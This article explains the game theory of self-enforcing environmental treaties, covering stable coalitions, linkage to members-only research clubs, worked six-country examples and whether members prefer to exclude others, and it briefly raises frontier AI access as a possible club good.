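# Tying environmental agreements to members-only research cooperation, and whether access to frontier AI fits the model

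## Why models of the early 1990s predicted small environmental coalitions

In the study of treaties, issue linkage is a rule that countries must sign two agreements together or neither. In the mid-1990s, the economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco proposed linking environmental treaties to research cooperation. A country that agreed to cut its emissions would also enter a research club, whose results only members would receive. They were responding to economic models from a few years earlier of how countries decide whether to join an environmental agreement. Those models often predicted that only two or three countries would sign and stay, even where every country would be better off if all of them did. Later papers relaxed the assumptions behind the research club one at a time. A newer question is whether access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time,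 could serve the same purpose as access to the club's research.

### Public goods and free-riding

A stable climate is a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not pay for it. Greenhouse gases mix evenly in the atmosphere, so a tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway avoids emitting helps Bangladesh as much as a tonne that Bangladesh avoids itself. But Norway alone pays for its cut. A government that counts only its own country's costs and benefits will therefore cut less than would be best for the world, and it has a reason to leave the expense to others, which economists call free-riding. A state can curb free-riding within its borders through taxes and regulations, but no authority can do the same to countries, so an agreement lasts only if each signatory finds that it is better off as a member. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition "self-enforcing".

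Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, distinguishes two kinds of free-riding. A country can stay out of a treaty, or it can sign and then break its promises. The models that led to the research club cover only the first kind and assume that signatories keep their promises, so their predictions are, if anything, too optimistic.

Early writers usually described the problem as a prisoners' dilemma. Two countries each do better by polluting, whatever the other does, so both pollute, although both would prefer that neither did. Taken literally, this implies that countries never cooperate on the environment. Yet Scott Barrett counted more than 140 multilateral treaties in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Many of these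 treaties had only some of the affected countries as members. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) recount in *International Environmental Agreements* that the theorists of the 1990s wanted a model in which some countries sign and others do not.

### The two-stage game

The model has two stages. In the first, n countries simultaneously decide whether to sign, without binding promises from one another. In the second, they choose their abatement, which is how much they reduce emissions. The k signatories choose theirs jointly to maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. Countries foresee the second stage when deciding whether to sign. Let P(k) be the payoff to each signatory when k countries have signed, and Q(k) the payoff to each outsider.

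A coalition is profitable if its members do better than they would with no agreement at all. It is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, that is, if P(k) is at least Q(k−1). The comparison uses k−1 because the coalition has one fewer member after a country leaves. It is externally stable if every outsider does better by staying out, that is, if Q(k) is greater than P(k+1). Both conditions assume that a country chooses membership if it would do equally well either way.

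Both stability conditions come from the theory of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms hold back output to raise the price while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. The firms outside the cartel earn more than the firms inside. George Stigler had noticed the same pattern in mergers in 1950, when he wrote that other firms give a merger's promoter every encouragement short of taking part. A cartel can still last, because a firm that leaves causes the price to fall and may lose more from the fall than it gains by selling freely. The paper proves that some stable cartel always exists when there is a finite number of identical firms. In its worked example, the stable cartel has three members, however many other firms the industry contains.

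Three papers applied the cartel model to environmental treaties, with a clean atmosphere taking the place of a high price: Hoel's *International Environment Conventions* (1992), Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Hoel credited the two-stage version of the model to an unpublished paper that Barrett wrote in 1989.

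In Hoel's model, the number of countries that sign and the amount they cut depend heavily on the stability condition. Hoel took 100 countries that suffer unequally from pollution and let the median signatory choose a common emission level. If a country signs whenever it prefers the agreement to having no agreement, 67 countries join and cut their emissions by about 45 per cent. If each country also compares signing with staying out while the others sign, only two countries join. Their emissions go from 0.99 to 0.98 of the unrestrained level, which Hoel called equivalent for all practical purposes to no cooperation.

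### An example with six countries

*Beyond Kyoto* (Carraro 1998), a paper for an OECD workshop, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Six identical countries each gain 1 from every unit abated, whichever country abates it. Abating q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

An outsider goes on abating until the next unit costs more than the 1 it brings home, and so it stops at q = 1. Members of a coalition count the benefit to all k of them, and each stops at q = k. Total abatement is then k² from the members plus 6 − k from the outsiders. With no agreement every country abates one unit and ends up with 6 − 1/2 = 5.5. Measured from that starting point, the payoffs are:

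P(k) = (k² + 6 − k − k²/2) − 5.5 = (k−1)²/2

Q(k) = (k² + 6 − k − 1/2) − 5.5 = k(k−1)

A member that leaves a coalition of k becomes an outsider to a coalition of k−1. Its gain from leaving is

Q(k−1) − P(k) = (k−1)(k−2) − (k−1)²/2 = (k−1)(k−3)/2.

| Signatories, k | Member's payoff, P(k) | Outsider's payoff, Q(k) | Member's gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
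| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| 6 | 12.5 | – | 7.5 |

A coalition of three is the largest that no member gains by leaving. It is also externally stable, because a fourth country would get 4.5 by joining and gets 6 by staying out. A coalition of two is not externally stable, because a third country gets 2 whether it joins or stays out, and therefore joins. In a coalition of all six, each country would earn 12.5, more than six times what a member of the stable coalition gets, but any one of them could leave and get 20.

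The limit arises because countries gain by leaving larger coalitions. When one country leaves a coalition of four, its own abatement drops from 4 units to 1 and its costs fall from 8 to 0.5, a saving of 7.5. The three remaining members now consider only three countries' benefits, so each cuts its abatement from 4 units to 3. Total abatement falls by 6 units, 3 from the country that left and 3 from the others, which reduces that country's benefits by 6. Its net gain is 1.5. In general, a country that leaves a coalition of k members saves (k²−1)/2 and loses 2(k−1). The saving grows with the square of the coalition's size and the loss only linearly, so the saving exceeds the loss in any coalition of more than three members.

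In the model, the only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members reduce their own abatement. Barrett points out in the FAO report that this punishment is credible because reducing abatement is now the members' best choice, and that it is mild for the same reason. Any harsher punishment would leave the members themselves worse off.

The stable coalition raises the six countries' combined payoff by 24 out of a possible 75, but 18 of the 24 go to the three countries that did not sign. Every country would rather be one of those outsiders, and because the countries are identical, the model does not determine which three sign. This differs from a prisoners' dilemma, in which no country would sign. Carraro and Siniscalco compare it to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve but will swerve if the other does not.

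As the number of countries rises, the stable coalition achieves a smaller share of the possible gains, because it stays at three members while the gains from full cooperation keep growing. In a ten-country case that Barrett worked through, with payoffs of the same form, three countries sign and secure about 12 per cent of the gain that all ten could have had. With 100 countries in Carraro's example, the share is about 0.12 per cent.

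### When outsiders raise their emissions

An outsider in the example abates one unit whatever the coalition does, but real outsiders may abate less when signatories abate more. Once signatories have cut emissions, a further unit of abatement may be worth less to everyone else. Finus describes a second channel through markets, in which signatories burn less oil, the price of oil falls, and other countries burn more of it. Both responses are called leakage.

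Carraro's paper includes a second set of payoffs for six countries, this time with leakage, and the coalition of three is no longer stable. With k signatories, each outsider gets 1/(8−k)², and the coalition as a whole gets the same amount, split equally among its k members. Without an agreement, each country gets 1/49. If two countries sign, each gets only 1/72, because the outsiders' extra emissions undo more than the pair gains by working together. Members do better than they would with no agreement only if five or six countries sign. In a coalition of five, each member gets 1/45 but could get 1/16 by leaving. In a coalition of six, each gets 1/24 but could get 1/9 by leaving. A member gains by leaving a coalition of any size, so countries keep leaving until no coalition remains.

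More leakage can sometimes increase the number of signatories. Carraro also reports simulations with five groups of countries: Japan, North America, the European Union, Eastern Europe with Russia, and China with India. Without leakage, three of the five sign. With some leakage none sign, but in one case with more leakage from Japan and the European Union, all five do. This happens because strong leakage makes small coalitions nearly useless but also reduces the gain from free-riding on a large one. The result looks fragile, because raising Japan's leakage rate from 1 to 5 per cent and the European Union's from 7 to 15, with the other rates unchanged, is enough to move from no coalition to one with all five.

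### How far the prediction depends on the assumptions

Carraro's example rests on three assumptions that later research-club models adopted and then, in several cases, dropped. The countries are identical. There is only one agreement, so countries that refuse it cannot form another among themselves. Membership is open, so any country may join without the members' consent. No member would want to turn a country away in this example, because P(k) rises with every new signatory.

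Allowing countries to differ does not by itself produce a large coalition, as Hoel's example of 100 unlike countries shows. Allowing more than one agreement matters more. If the six countries can form two separate agreements of three, each country gets 8, and the total rises from 24 to 48. Carraro found this arrangement stable when there is no leakage, but cautioned that the result depends on the definition of stability and does not hold in general.

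The definition also matters within a single agreement, because it assumes that a country considering leaving expects the others to carry on. Some theorists, among them Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, assume instead that the whole agreement collapses when anyone leaves. All six countries then stay, since each gets 12.5 by staying and nothing by leaving. But the threat of collapse may not be credible, because after one departure the other five would still get 8 each by continuing and 0 if they gave up. Neumayer (2001), in *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation...*, raises the same objection to clauses that bring a treaty into force only when a minimum number of countries have joined, because if too few sign, those that did can always renegotiate a lower minimum.

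The number three depends largely on the shape of the cost curve. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, proved that a stable coalition never exceeds three when benefits rise in proportion to abatement and the cost of each further unit rises at a constant or increasing rate. When that rise can slow down, for instance because a country switches from one abatement technology to another, they found that stable coalitions can be of any size. Barrett had already found that anywhere from none of the countries to all of them sign, depending on the formulas for costs and benefits. Across these formulas, an agreement adds little to the world's welfare when many countries are involved, because large coalitions form only where there is little to gain.

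Karp and Simon illustrate this with an example from Barrett's later work. Each country can abate at most one unit, at a cost of c, and every country gains 1 from each unit abated. Signatories abate only if there are at least c of them, so the stable coalition has just enough members to make abatement worthwhile, and if any member left, the rest would stop abating. With 100 countries and a c of 2, two countries sign and secure a net gain of 196 out of a possible 9,800. If c is 90, 90 countries sign and the treaty looks far more successful because it secures 900 out of a possible 1,000, but there is much less to gain.

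Actual treaties fit the prediction of small coalitions reasonably well, although they hardly test it. Finus notes that by 2002 the UN's framework convention on climate change, which set no specific limits, had 186 parties, while 38 industrialised countries had accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases, with 181 members, looks like a counterexample, but Neumayer cites a statistical study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler which suggests that the main producers would have made most of the cuts in these gases out of self-interest anyway. Nobody can observe what countries would have done without a treaty, so such comparisons remain uncertain. Theorists still start from the pessimistic result. *Shaping Climate Cooperation* (Diamantoudi, Hnatyshyn and Sartzetakis, 2025), for example, does so before adding moral norms to the model.

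### What issue linkage was first meant to solve

Economists looked for ways to enlarge the coalition, and an obvious one was to pay countries to join. In the six-country example, three signatories could afford to bring in a fourth. The fourth would need 1.5 on top of a member's payoff to match what it gets outside, and each of the three would gain 2.5 from its joining. But after paying 0.5, each of the three would be left with a payoff of 4 and could get 6 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco concluded in their 1993 paper that such transfers can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment to cooperate, which the countries lack. Trade sanctions against outsiders run into a similar difficulty, since they also hurt the countries that impose them.

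Issue linkage was another candidate, though its first proponents in environmental economics meant it for a different problem, that of countries that lose from one treaty and gain from another. Suppose a pollution treaty would leave one country 3 worse off and its neighbour 5 better off, and a trade treaty would do the reverse. Neither treaty would get both signatures on its own, but signing the two together would leave each country 2 better off without any money changing hands. Carraro traces the idea to *Interconnected games and international environmental problems* (Folmer, van Mouche and Ragland, 1993) and a 1996 paper by Herman Cesar and Aart de Zeeuw. Neumayer objects that it is much older than Carraro suggests, and finds it in work on negotiation and international relations by Fred Iklé (1964), Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett (1979), Ernst Haas (1980) and James Sebenius (1983).

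A swap of this kind helps when a treaty is unprofitable for some of the countries it needs. In the six-country example, however, every coalition is profitable for all its members, and they leave because they would gain even more outside. A second treaty could keep them in only if its benefits were limited to members, so Carraro and Siniscalco turned to research that members could keep to themselves.

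## The 1995–1997 result: a research club can hold a larger coalition together

Economists call a benefit that members can share among themselves and withhold from outsiders, such as research results, a club good. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (1995), Carraro and Siniscalco linked an environmental agreement, which countries had reason to leave, to a research and development (R&D) agreement, which would make every country better off and would last on its own. The Centre for Economic Policy Research issued it as a discussion paper in April 1995, and in 1997 it became a chapter of a book that Carraro edited.

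### How the model works

The model has one firm in each country. The firms all sell on a single world market, and there are few enough of them that each one's output affects the price. El-Sayed and Rubio (2013), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change*, describe the order of decisions:

1. Each government decides whether to sign.
2. The governments that signed jointly set an emission target for their firms and require them to share research to a fixed degree. Every other government acts alone.
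3. The firms choose, at the same time and each for itself, how much research to do and how much to produce.

Research lowers a firm's production costs and also the pollution from each unit it makes. Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, uses the same formula for emissions as Carraro and Siniscalco:

emissions = (θ − y) × q

Here q is the firm's output, θ is the pollution per unit of output if nobody does research, and y is all the research the firm benefits from. If y reached θ, the firm could produce without polluting.

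The size of y depends on whether the firm's country has signed. Let x be the research that the firm does itself, and let s be the spillover, the part of one country's research from which another country benefits. Then:

y = x + s × (the research of all other members), for a firm in a member country

y = x, for a firm in any other country

Suppose six countries have signed, each firm does 10 units of research, and s is 0.5. Each firm then benefits from its own 10 units and half of its partners' 50, for a total of 35. A firm outside the club that did the same amount of research would benefit only from its own 10. If θ is 50, a member's firm emits 15 for every unit it produces and the outsider emits 40. Doing 35 units of research alone would cost the outsider more than twelve times as much as doing 10, because in the model the cost of research rises with the square of the amount.

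Carraro and Siniscalco based this cost curve on 1988 work by Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, which examined what happens when competing firms cooperate on research that also benefits their rivals. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin were also among the economists whose study of cartels had supplied the stability conditions.

Rubio explains that members share their research and avoid duplicating it, but do not agree on how much each will do. In a later model of a treaty on research alone, El-Sayed and Rubio found that sharing results encourages countries to join, while deciding jointly how much to invest discourages them, because members then take on larger costs than outsiders. They suggest that governments could arrange the sharing through patent agreements, technology transfers or joint research projects.

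Carraro and Siniscalco make the strong assumption that outsiders get none of the club's research benefit. Excludability, written e, is the share of that benefit that outsiders do not get, so they set e at 1. If everything leaked, e would be 0. Carraro and Marchiori (2003) write in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that the excludability of real research depends on whether inventors can patent their results and on how long and how broadly the patents protect them.

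### What a firm loses when its country leaves

A country that leaves the club loses its partners' research and must then compete with them. Carraro and Marchiori describe the market as a Cournot oligopoly, in which a few firms each choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. A firm with lower costs than its rivals wins a larger share of the market.

An invented example, which leaves out emissions and the cost of research, shows how much this can matter. Six firms, one from each country, sell a product whose price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. Each firm sells 10 units at a price of 40 and earns 100. If all six share research and this lowers the unit cost to 23, each firm sells 11 units at a price of 34 and earns 121. If one country then leaves, its firm's unit cost returns to 30 while the other five stay at 23. The price settles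 at 35, and the firm that left sells only 5 units and earns 25.

The club had raised this firm's profit by 21, but leaving costs it 96. The firm loses the other 75 because its rivals can now undercut it, so it ends up worse off than if the club had never existed. A research club among competitors can therefore hold its members more firmly than the value of the research alone would suggest. The five remaining firms earn 144 each, more than when the sixth was a member, so they may not want it back. Carraro and Siniscalco noticed this complication, and later work took it up.

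### What Carraro and Siniscalco found

Carraro and Siniscalco showed their result in a numerical example and did not prove it in general. In the example, the grand coalition of all n countries is stable once the environmental agreement is tied to the research agreement.

Rubio points out that they did not evaluate how much the countries would gain from this cooperation. The 1995 paper's abstract does mention a discussion of whether the linkage is optimal. But Carraro later used "optimal" for the coalition that gives a particular country the highest payoff, and that payoff doesn't show how much better off the world would be.

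The omission matters because, in models of this kind, a large coalition can produce only small gains. In Barrett's example, 90 of 100 countries sign a treaty that achieves little. Full membership of the linked agreement might mean that countries had agreed to deep cuts, or that the cuts were so shallow that nobody minded making them. Rubio gives a similar warning based on Barrett's later work on new technologies, in which every country may take part without any gaining much.

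Other economists tend to cite a weaker version of the result. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, say that the stable coalition grows if members benefit more from one another's research than outsiders do. This version does not imply that every country will sign.

In their 1997 survey, Carraro and Siniscalco wrote that linking an environmental agreement to research cooperation can enlarge its coalition when few of the innovations spill over to countries that did not sign. But they concluded from the literature as a whole that agreements among all players "are most unlikely to exist". A year later, Carraro wrote that linkage might bring in every country if the countries are alike, depending on how much the club good is worth compared with the public good.

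### Weighing free-riding against lost research

Carraro and Marchiori express that comparison as an inequality. Let P_A(k) and Q_A(k) be the payoffs from abatement to a member and to an outsider when k countries have signed, and let P_R(k) and Q_R(k) be their payoffs from research. If the two kinds of payoff simply add up, a member of the linked agreement stays when

P_A(k) + P_R(k) ≥ Q_A(k−1) + Q_R(k−1).

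Moving the abatement payoffs to one side and the research payoffs to the other gives

Q_A(k−1) − P_A(k) ≤ P_R(k) − Q_R(k−1).

The left side is what a country gains by free-riding on the others' abatement, and the right side is what it loses by leaving the research club. The linked agreement is internally stable as long as the gain is no larger than the loss.

The inequality also limits the size of a linked coalition. In any coalition larger than the environmental agreement could sustain by itself, the left side is positive, because members would gain by free-riding. For the linked coalition to hold, the right side must be positive too, so a country must still do better inside the research club than outside it at that size. Carraro and Marchiori conclude that the linked coalition can never be larger than the research club would be on its own.

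### A research club for the six countries

The inequality is easy to apply to the example of six identical countries, in which only three sign if there is no club. Suppose now that a treaty member also gains v from each of its research partners, and that outsiders gain nothing. In a coalition of k countries each member has k−1 partners, so its research is worth v(k−1), and it loses all of this if it leaves. The gain from free-riding on abatement is (k−1)(k−3)/2, as before. A member therefore stays if

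(k−1)(k−3)/2 ≤ v(k−1).

Dividing both sides by k−1 gives (k−3)/2 ≤ v, or

k ≤ 3 + 2v.

The stable coalition size is the largest whole number no greater than 3 + 2v, capped at n. A smaller coalition is not externally stable, because another country would do at least as well by joining. The table compares a country's gain from free-riding with the research it would lose, for three values of v.

| Members, k | Gain from free-riding on abatement | Research lost if v = 0.5 | Research lost if v = 1 | Research lost if v = 1.5 |
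|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Stable size | 3 without a club | 4 | 5 | 6 |

With a v of 0.5, the gain and the loss are equal at four members, and a fifth country would do better outside. A v of 1 keeps five countries in, and a v of 1.5 keeps all six. With all six in, each country gets 12.5 from abatement and 7.5 from research, and the total of 20 equals what it could get by leaving and free-riding on the other five. A club with a v below 0.5 adds no signatories, because a fourth country would still prefer to stay out.

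Even a modest club makes a large difference to the climate in this example. A fourth signatory raises the six countries' combined gain from abatement from 24 to 42, a fifth raises it to 60, and a sixth to the full 75. These figures exclude the value of the research.

The effect depends on linking the two agreements. If countries could sign either one alone, all six would join the research club, since a country gains nothing by staying out, but only three would sign the climate treaty. With a v of 1.5, those three would get 9.5 each and the other three 13.5 each, compared with 20 each under linkage.

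The example also shows why a research club can succeed where payments between countries failed. Payments only redistribute the gains from abatement, while the club adds a benefit that a country loses if it leaves. Four signatories together earn 18 from abatement, but keeping them all in would take 24, because each could get 6 by leaving. A club with a v of 0.5 gives each member another 1.5, or 6 in total, which is exactly the shortfall.

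### How large the prize must be

To hold all n countries, v must be at least (n−3)/2. Each country has n−1 partners in the grand coalition, so its research must be worth at least (n−1)(n−3)/2. Full cooperation on abatement is worth (n−1)²/2 to each country. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the required prize as a share of the gain from full cooperation:

(n−3)/(n−1)

| Countries, n | Required v | Research prize per country | Gain per country from full cooperation on abatement | Prize as a share of the gain |
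|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 8.5 | 161.5 | 180.5 | 89% |
| 100 | 48.5 | 4,801.5 | 4,900.5 | 98% |

With six countries, membership of the club must be worth 60 per cent as much to each country as jointly solving the whole environmental problem. With twenty countries the share is 89 per cent, and with a hundred it is nearly 100 per cent. The share rises because a country that leaves a large coalition still gets almost all the benefit of the others' abatement and avoids the cost of its own.

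These numbers come from calculations in the six-country example and its larger versions, not from the 1997 chapter, whose model includes firms, prices and a world market that the example leaves out.

The percentages do not depend on the assumption that each partner adds the same amount. For the grand coalition to hold, the total that a country would lose by leaving must reach (n−1)(n−3)/2, whether it comes from many partners or from one shared laboratory. The assumption does matter for smaller coalitions. Suppose that membership is worth a fixed amount W, however many countries belong. The condition then becomes (k−1)(k−3) ≤ 2W, and the largest stable coalition has 2 + √(1 + 2W) members, rounded down. Four countries need a W of 1.5, six need 7.5, eight need 17.5 and ten need 31.5, so W must rise much faster than membership.

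For a given value of a partner, v, the number of signatories does not depend on how many countries there are in the world. When v is 1.5, six countries stay in the treaty whether the world has six countries or a hundred. With a hundred countries, the treaty secures about 0.6 per cent of the possible gains from abatement, which is five times what three signatories achieve but still very little.

Competition between firms could make the requirement easier to meet. In the example, a country that leaves loses exactly what the club added to its payoff. In the invented market with six firms, a firm that left lost more than four times what the club had added to its profit, because its rivals kept their lower costs. The loss from leaving is what must reach 60 or 89 per cent, so research benefits that look too small might be enough if firms in the member countries compete closely. The size of this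 effect depends on the market, and the invented case doesn't show how large it would be in real industries.

### Subsidies and imperfect information

In the 1997 book *International Environmental Negotiations*, Carraro and Siniscalco's chapter is followed by Yannis Katsoulacos's *R&D Spillovers, Cooperation, Subsidies and International Agreements*. Katsoulacos also links environmental cooperation to research cooperation, but adds research subsidies. In their survey, Carraro and Siniscalco describe his work as an extension to asymmetric information, where some parties know things that others do not.

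Subsidies can help with a weakness of the original model. In that model, each firm decides how much research to do and pays for it alone, while its partners, who are also its competitors, share the benefit. Each firm therefore has a reason to do less research than would be best for the club as a whole. If every firm does less, the members have little to share, and a country loses little by leaving. A government that subsidises research can get its firms to do more, which makes membership more valuable to the other countries, although its own taxpayers pay for it.

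Information matters because a government cannot easily check whether a foreign firm has shared everything it knows. A firm that shares its routine results and withholds its best ones stays ahead of its rivals and still receives their research. A country stays in the club because of the research it expects to receive, so suspicion alone can weaken the club. In the six-country example, a v of 1.5 is just enough to hold all six. If each country expects to receive only two-thirds of what its partners have promised, v is in effect 1, and one country leaves. Emissions treaties have a similar problem, but satellites and fuel statistics give at least some evidence of what a country emits, while withheld research leaves much less.

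### Comparison with trade sanctions

In the same years Barrett proposed linking environmental protection to trade, so that a country that refused the treaty would face trade sanctions. In the inequality, a sanction has the same effect as losing access to the research. A penalty of 7.5 on any country that left would hold all six countries together, just as a research club with a v of 1.5 does. One advantage of sanctions is that nobody has to impose them if every country signs, whereas a research club must produce research worth 7.5 to each member. But Carraro and Siniscalco doubted that governments would carry out such self-damaging threats if a country refused, especially as some would lose more than others by doing so. Sartzetakis (2018) summarises a well-known later study by William Nordhaus (2015), in which trade penalties on non-participants produce a large stable coalition that cuts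 emissions deeply. That study takes the tariffs as given, so it is good evidence of what sanctions could achieve if governments imposed them, but not of whether governments would. Members of a research club might also hesitate to exclude a country, since they would lose what it would have contributed, but they would not have to tax their own imports.

### The assumptions behind the result

Some of these assumptions come from the 1997 model, and others come from Carraro and Marchiori's general account of linkage or from the six-country example.

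- The countries are identical, and so are their firms.
- Outsiders get none of the club's research, so e is 1.
- The research is worth enough to outweigh the gain from free-riding. In the six-country example each new partner also adds as much as the one before.
- The payoffs from the two agreements add up without affecting each other. In practice, research that makes abatement cheaper would also change what a country gains by free-riding.
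- Members carry out the exclusion. They do not quietly go on sharing research with a country that has left the climate treaty.
- Membership is open to any country that is willing to sign both agreements.
- There is only one linked agreement, and countries that stay out cannot set up a rival research club among themselves.
- Signatories keep their promises, both to cut emissions and to share their results.
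- A country that considers leaving expects the others to stay and to go on sharing research with one another.
- The two agreements remain tied together. Carraro and Marchiori point out that no authority above the states can impose such a rule, so the countries themselves would have to want it.
- Countries decide only once whether to sign. The model has no later period in which a country could leave and take with it the research that it had already received.

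## 1997–2004: members may prefer a smaller club than the stable one

Members of the research club in the six-country example have no reason to turn a country away, because each new partner adds as much to a member's payoff as the one before. In the invented market with six firms, members do have a reason to exclude a firm, because the other five earn more after one leaves. Carraro and Siniscalco argued in 1997 that a club's members may want fewer partners than are willing to join, so the stable coalition may be larger than the one they would choose.

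### Why the payoff from research can rise and then fall

Carraro and Marchiori explain that a firm in the club gains both from lower costs and from the customers it takes from firms outside. The cost saving grows as more countries bring in their research, although Carraro and Siniscalco expect diminishing returns. The market advantage depends on having outsiders to undercut, so it shrinks as they join and disappears once every country is in and all firms have the same costs. A member's payoff from research can therefore rise with membership while the club is small and fall when it is large, a pattern economists call hump-shaped.

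One more term brings this into the six-country example. Suppose that v, the value of each research partner, is 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 needed to hold all six countries together. Outsiders get none of the research. Each member also has a competitive advantage worth

2(k−1)(6−k).

Here k−1 is the number of partners whose research lowers the member's costs, and 6−k is the number of countries whose firms it can undercut. The advantage is zero if the country has no partners or if no country is left outside.

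| Members, k | Abatement | Partners' research | Competitive advantage | Member's total payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8 | 10.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 12 | 17.2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 12 | 21.3 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.4 | 8 | 22.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 8 | 0 | 20.5 | – |

If any country may join, the stable coalition includes all six. Each member gets 20.5 and would get 20 by leaving, and at every smaller size an outsider gains by signing. But members would prefer a coalition of five, in which each would get 22.4, if they could refuse the sixth country. Admitting it would bring each of them another 4.5 from abatement and 1.6 from research, but each would lose the 8 it earns from its competitive advantage, a net loss of 1.9.

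A refusal would also be bad for the climate, because total abatement would be 26 units instead of 36. The six countries' combined gain from abatement would be 60 instead of 75.

The members want to exclude the sixth country only because the competitive advantage is large. If the multiplier in the formula were 1.5 instead of 2, each of the five would gain 0.1 by admitting it. Carraro likewise expects exclusion only when research benefits are large enough relative to environmental ones. This complicates the earlier finding that competition between firms strengthens a research club, because competition means members lose more by leaving but also gives them a reason to keep others out.

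The example assumes, for simplicity, that an outsider loses nothing when members undercut its firms. If outsiders did lose, members would be even less willing to leave and the sixth country would be more eager to join, but the other five would still prefer a club of five.

Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that linked negotiations can divide countries into three groups: members, countries that want to join but are refused, and free-riders that prefer to stay out. The example above has five members, one refused country and no free-riders. All three groups appear if v is 1 and the multiplier is 3. A member then gets 25.5 in a coalition of four, 24 in a coalition of five and 17.5 in a coalition of six. Members prefer a coalition of four, but the stable size is five, because a sixth country would get 17.5 by joining and 20 by staying out.

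Refused countries are harder to distinguish from free-riders than this suggests. If the four members close the coalition, each of the two outsiders gets 12 but would get 24 as a fifth member, so both would like to join. Either one would be a free-rider only if the other had been let in first.

### Open and exclusive membership

Who decides on entry determines whether the coalition has five or six members. Under open membership, the rule in the models so far, a country joins by signing, while under exclusive membership it also needs the existing members' consent.

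Yi and Shin (2000), in *Endogenous formation of research coalitions with spillovers*, model exclusive membership as a game, which Carraro and Siniscalco knew from a 1994 draft. Heumesser (2008), in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, explains that all countries simultaneously list the partners they want. Countries with identical lists form a coalition, which any member can leave without permission. If country 3 lists only itself and country 4 lists countries 3 and 4, country 3 can join country 4 by changing its list, but country 4 cannot join country 3 unless country 3 agrees.

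In the six-country example, five countries can list one another and omit the sixth, which then cannot join. None of the five would leave, because a country that left would get 12 instead of 22.4. A coalition of all six also survives if countries can change their lists only one at a time, because a country that drops out alone gets 20 instead of 20.5. To choose between these outcomes, Yi and Shin use a stricter test, the coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. An outcome passes if no group of countries can gain by changing its lists together, counting only changes that the group would then stick to. The coalition of six fails because five countries can gain by dropping the sixth together, and none of them would want to change again. If only one agreement is on offer, the coalition of five passes.

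*Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi 1998) reaches the same conclusion for competing firms. In its model, each firm owns one asset, such as a piece of technical knowledge, and a firm's costs fall with the number of assets in its venture. Yi proves that if ventures are open, every firm ends up in the same one, because a firm in a small venture always gains by moving to one at least as large. If members can refuse entry, the firms usually do not all end up together. A newcomer gains access to everything the members have pooled, while they gain only one more asset, so it catches up with them and their profits may fall even though their costs have fallen too.

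Yi's simplest case, which comes from a 1995 paper by Francis Bloch, can be illustrated with six firms. Suppose the price is 42 minus total output, and each firm's unit cost is 20 minus the number of firms in its venture. If all six share, each has a unit cost of 14 and earns 16. If five share and refuse to admit the sixth, their unit cost is 15 and the sixth firm's is 19. Each of the five then earns 19.6, and the sixth earns 0.2.

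The sixth firm cannot afford an admission fee that the five members would accept, because it would gain 15.8 by joining and they would together lose 18.1. Yi explains that when all firms have low costs, they produce more, which lowers the price and can reduce the industry's total profit. A fee can work in a larger market. If the price is 84 minus total output, the sixth firm gains 58.7 by joining and the five together lose 43.8. In the six-country example, a fee fails by a wide margin, because the sixth country gains 0.5 and the others lose 9.5.

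Members do not always want to keep others out. In one of Yi's examples, the savings accelerate so sharply as assets are added that members admit every firm. Their decision depends on how much the last asset is worth compared with those already in the pool. If a club needed the last country's data or laboratories to make everyone else's useful, its members would have less reason to refuse that country.

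When members refuse to admit a firm, society as a whole loses. Yi shows that the sum of consumers' gains and firms' profits is highest when every firm belongs. In one case, three of four firms exclude the fourth, and the total is 21.5 per cent below its maximum. Heumesser describes a similar result from a 1995 model by Poyago-Theotoky, in which members of a research coalition stop admitting others once a newcomer would reduce their own profits, even though at some levels of spillover a larger coalition would have higher total profits.

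Such disputes have reached the courts. Yi cites Dean Witter, the issuer of the Discover card, which complained that Visa had harmed it by refusing to let it join its network. Visa replied that its rules protected the investments it had already made. Yi's model leaves out investment, so it cannot settle that argument. Yi accepts, however, that early members may invest less if latecomers can share the results, and mentions entry fees as a remedy. Governments can also press firms to combine, but no comparable authority can make states open a research club. In 1993 three rival groups developing high-definition television formed a single alliance after the US Federal Communications Commission strongly urged them to.

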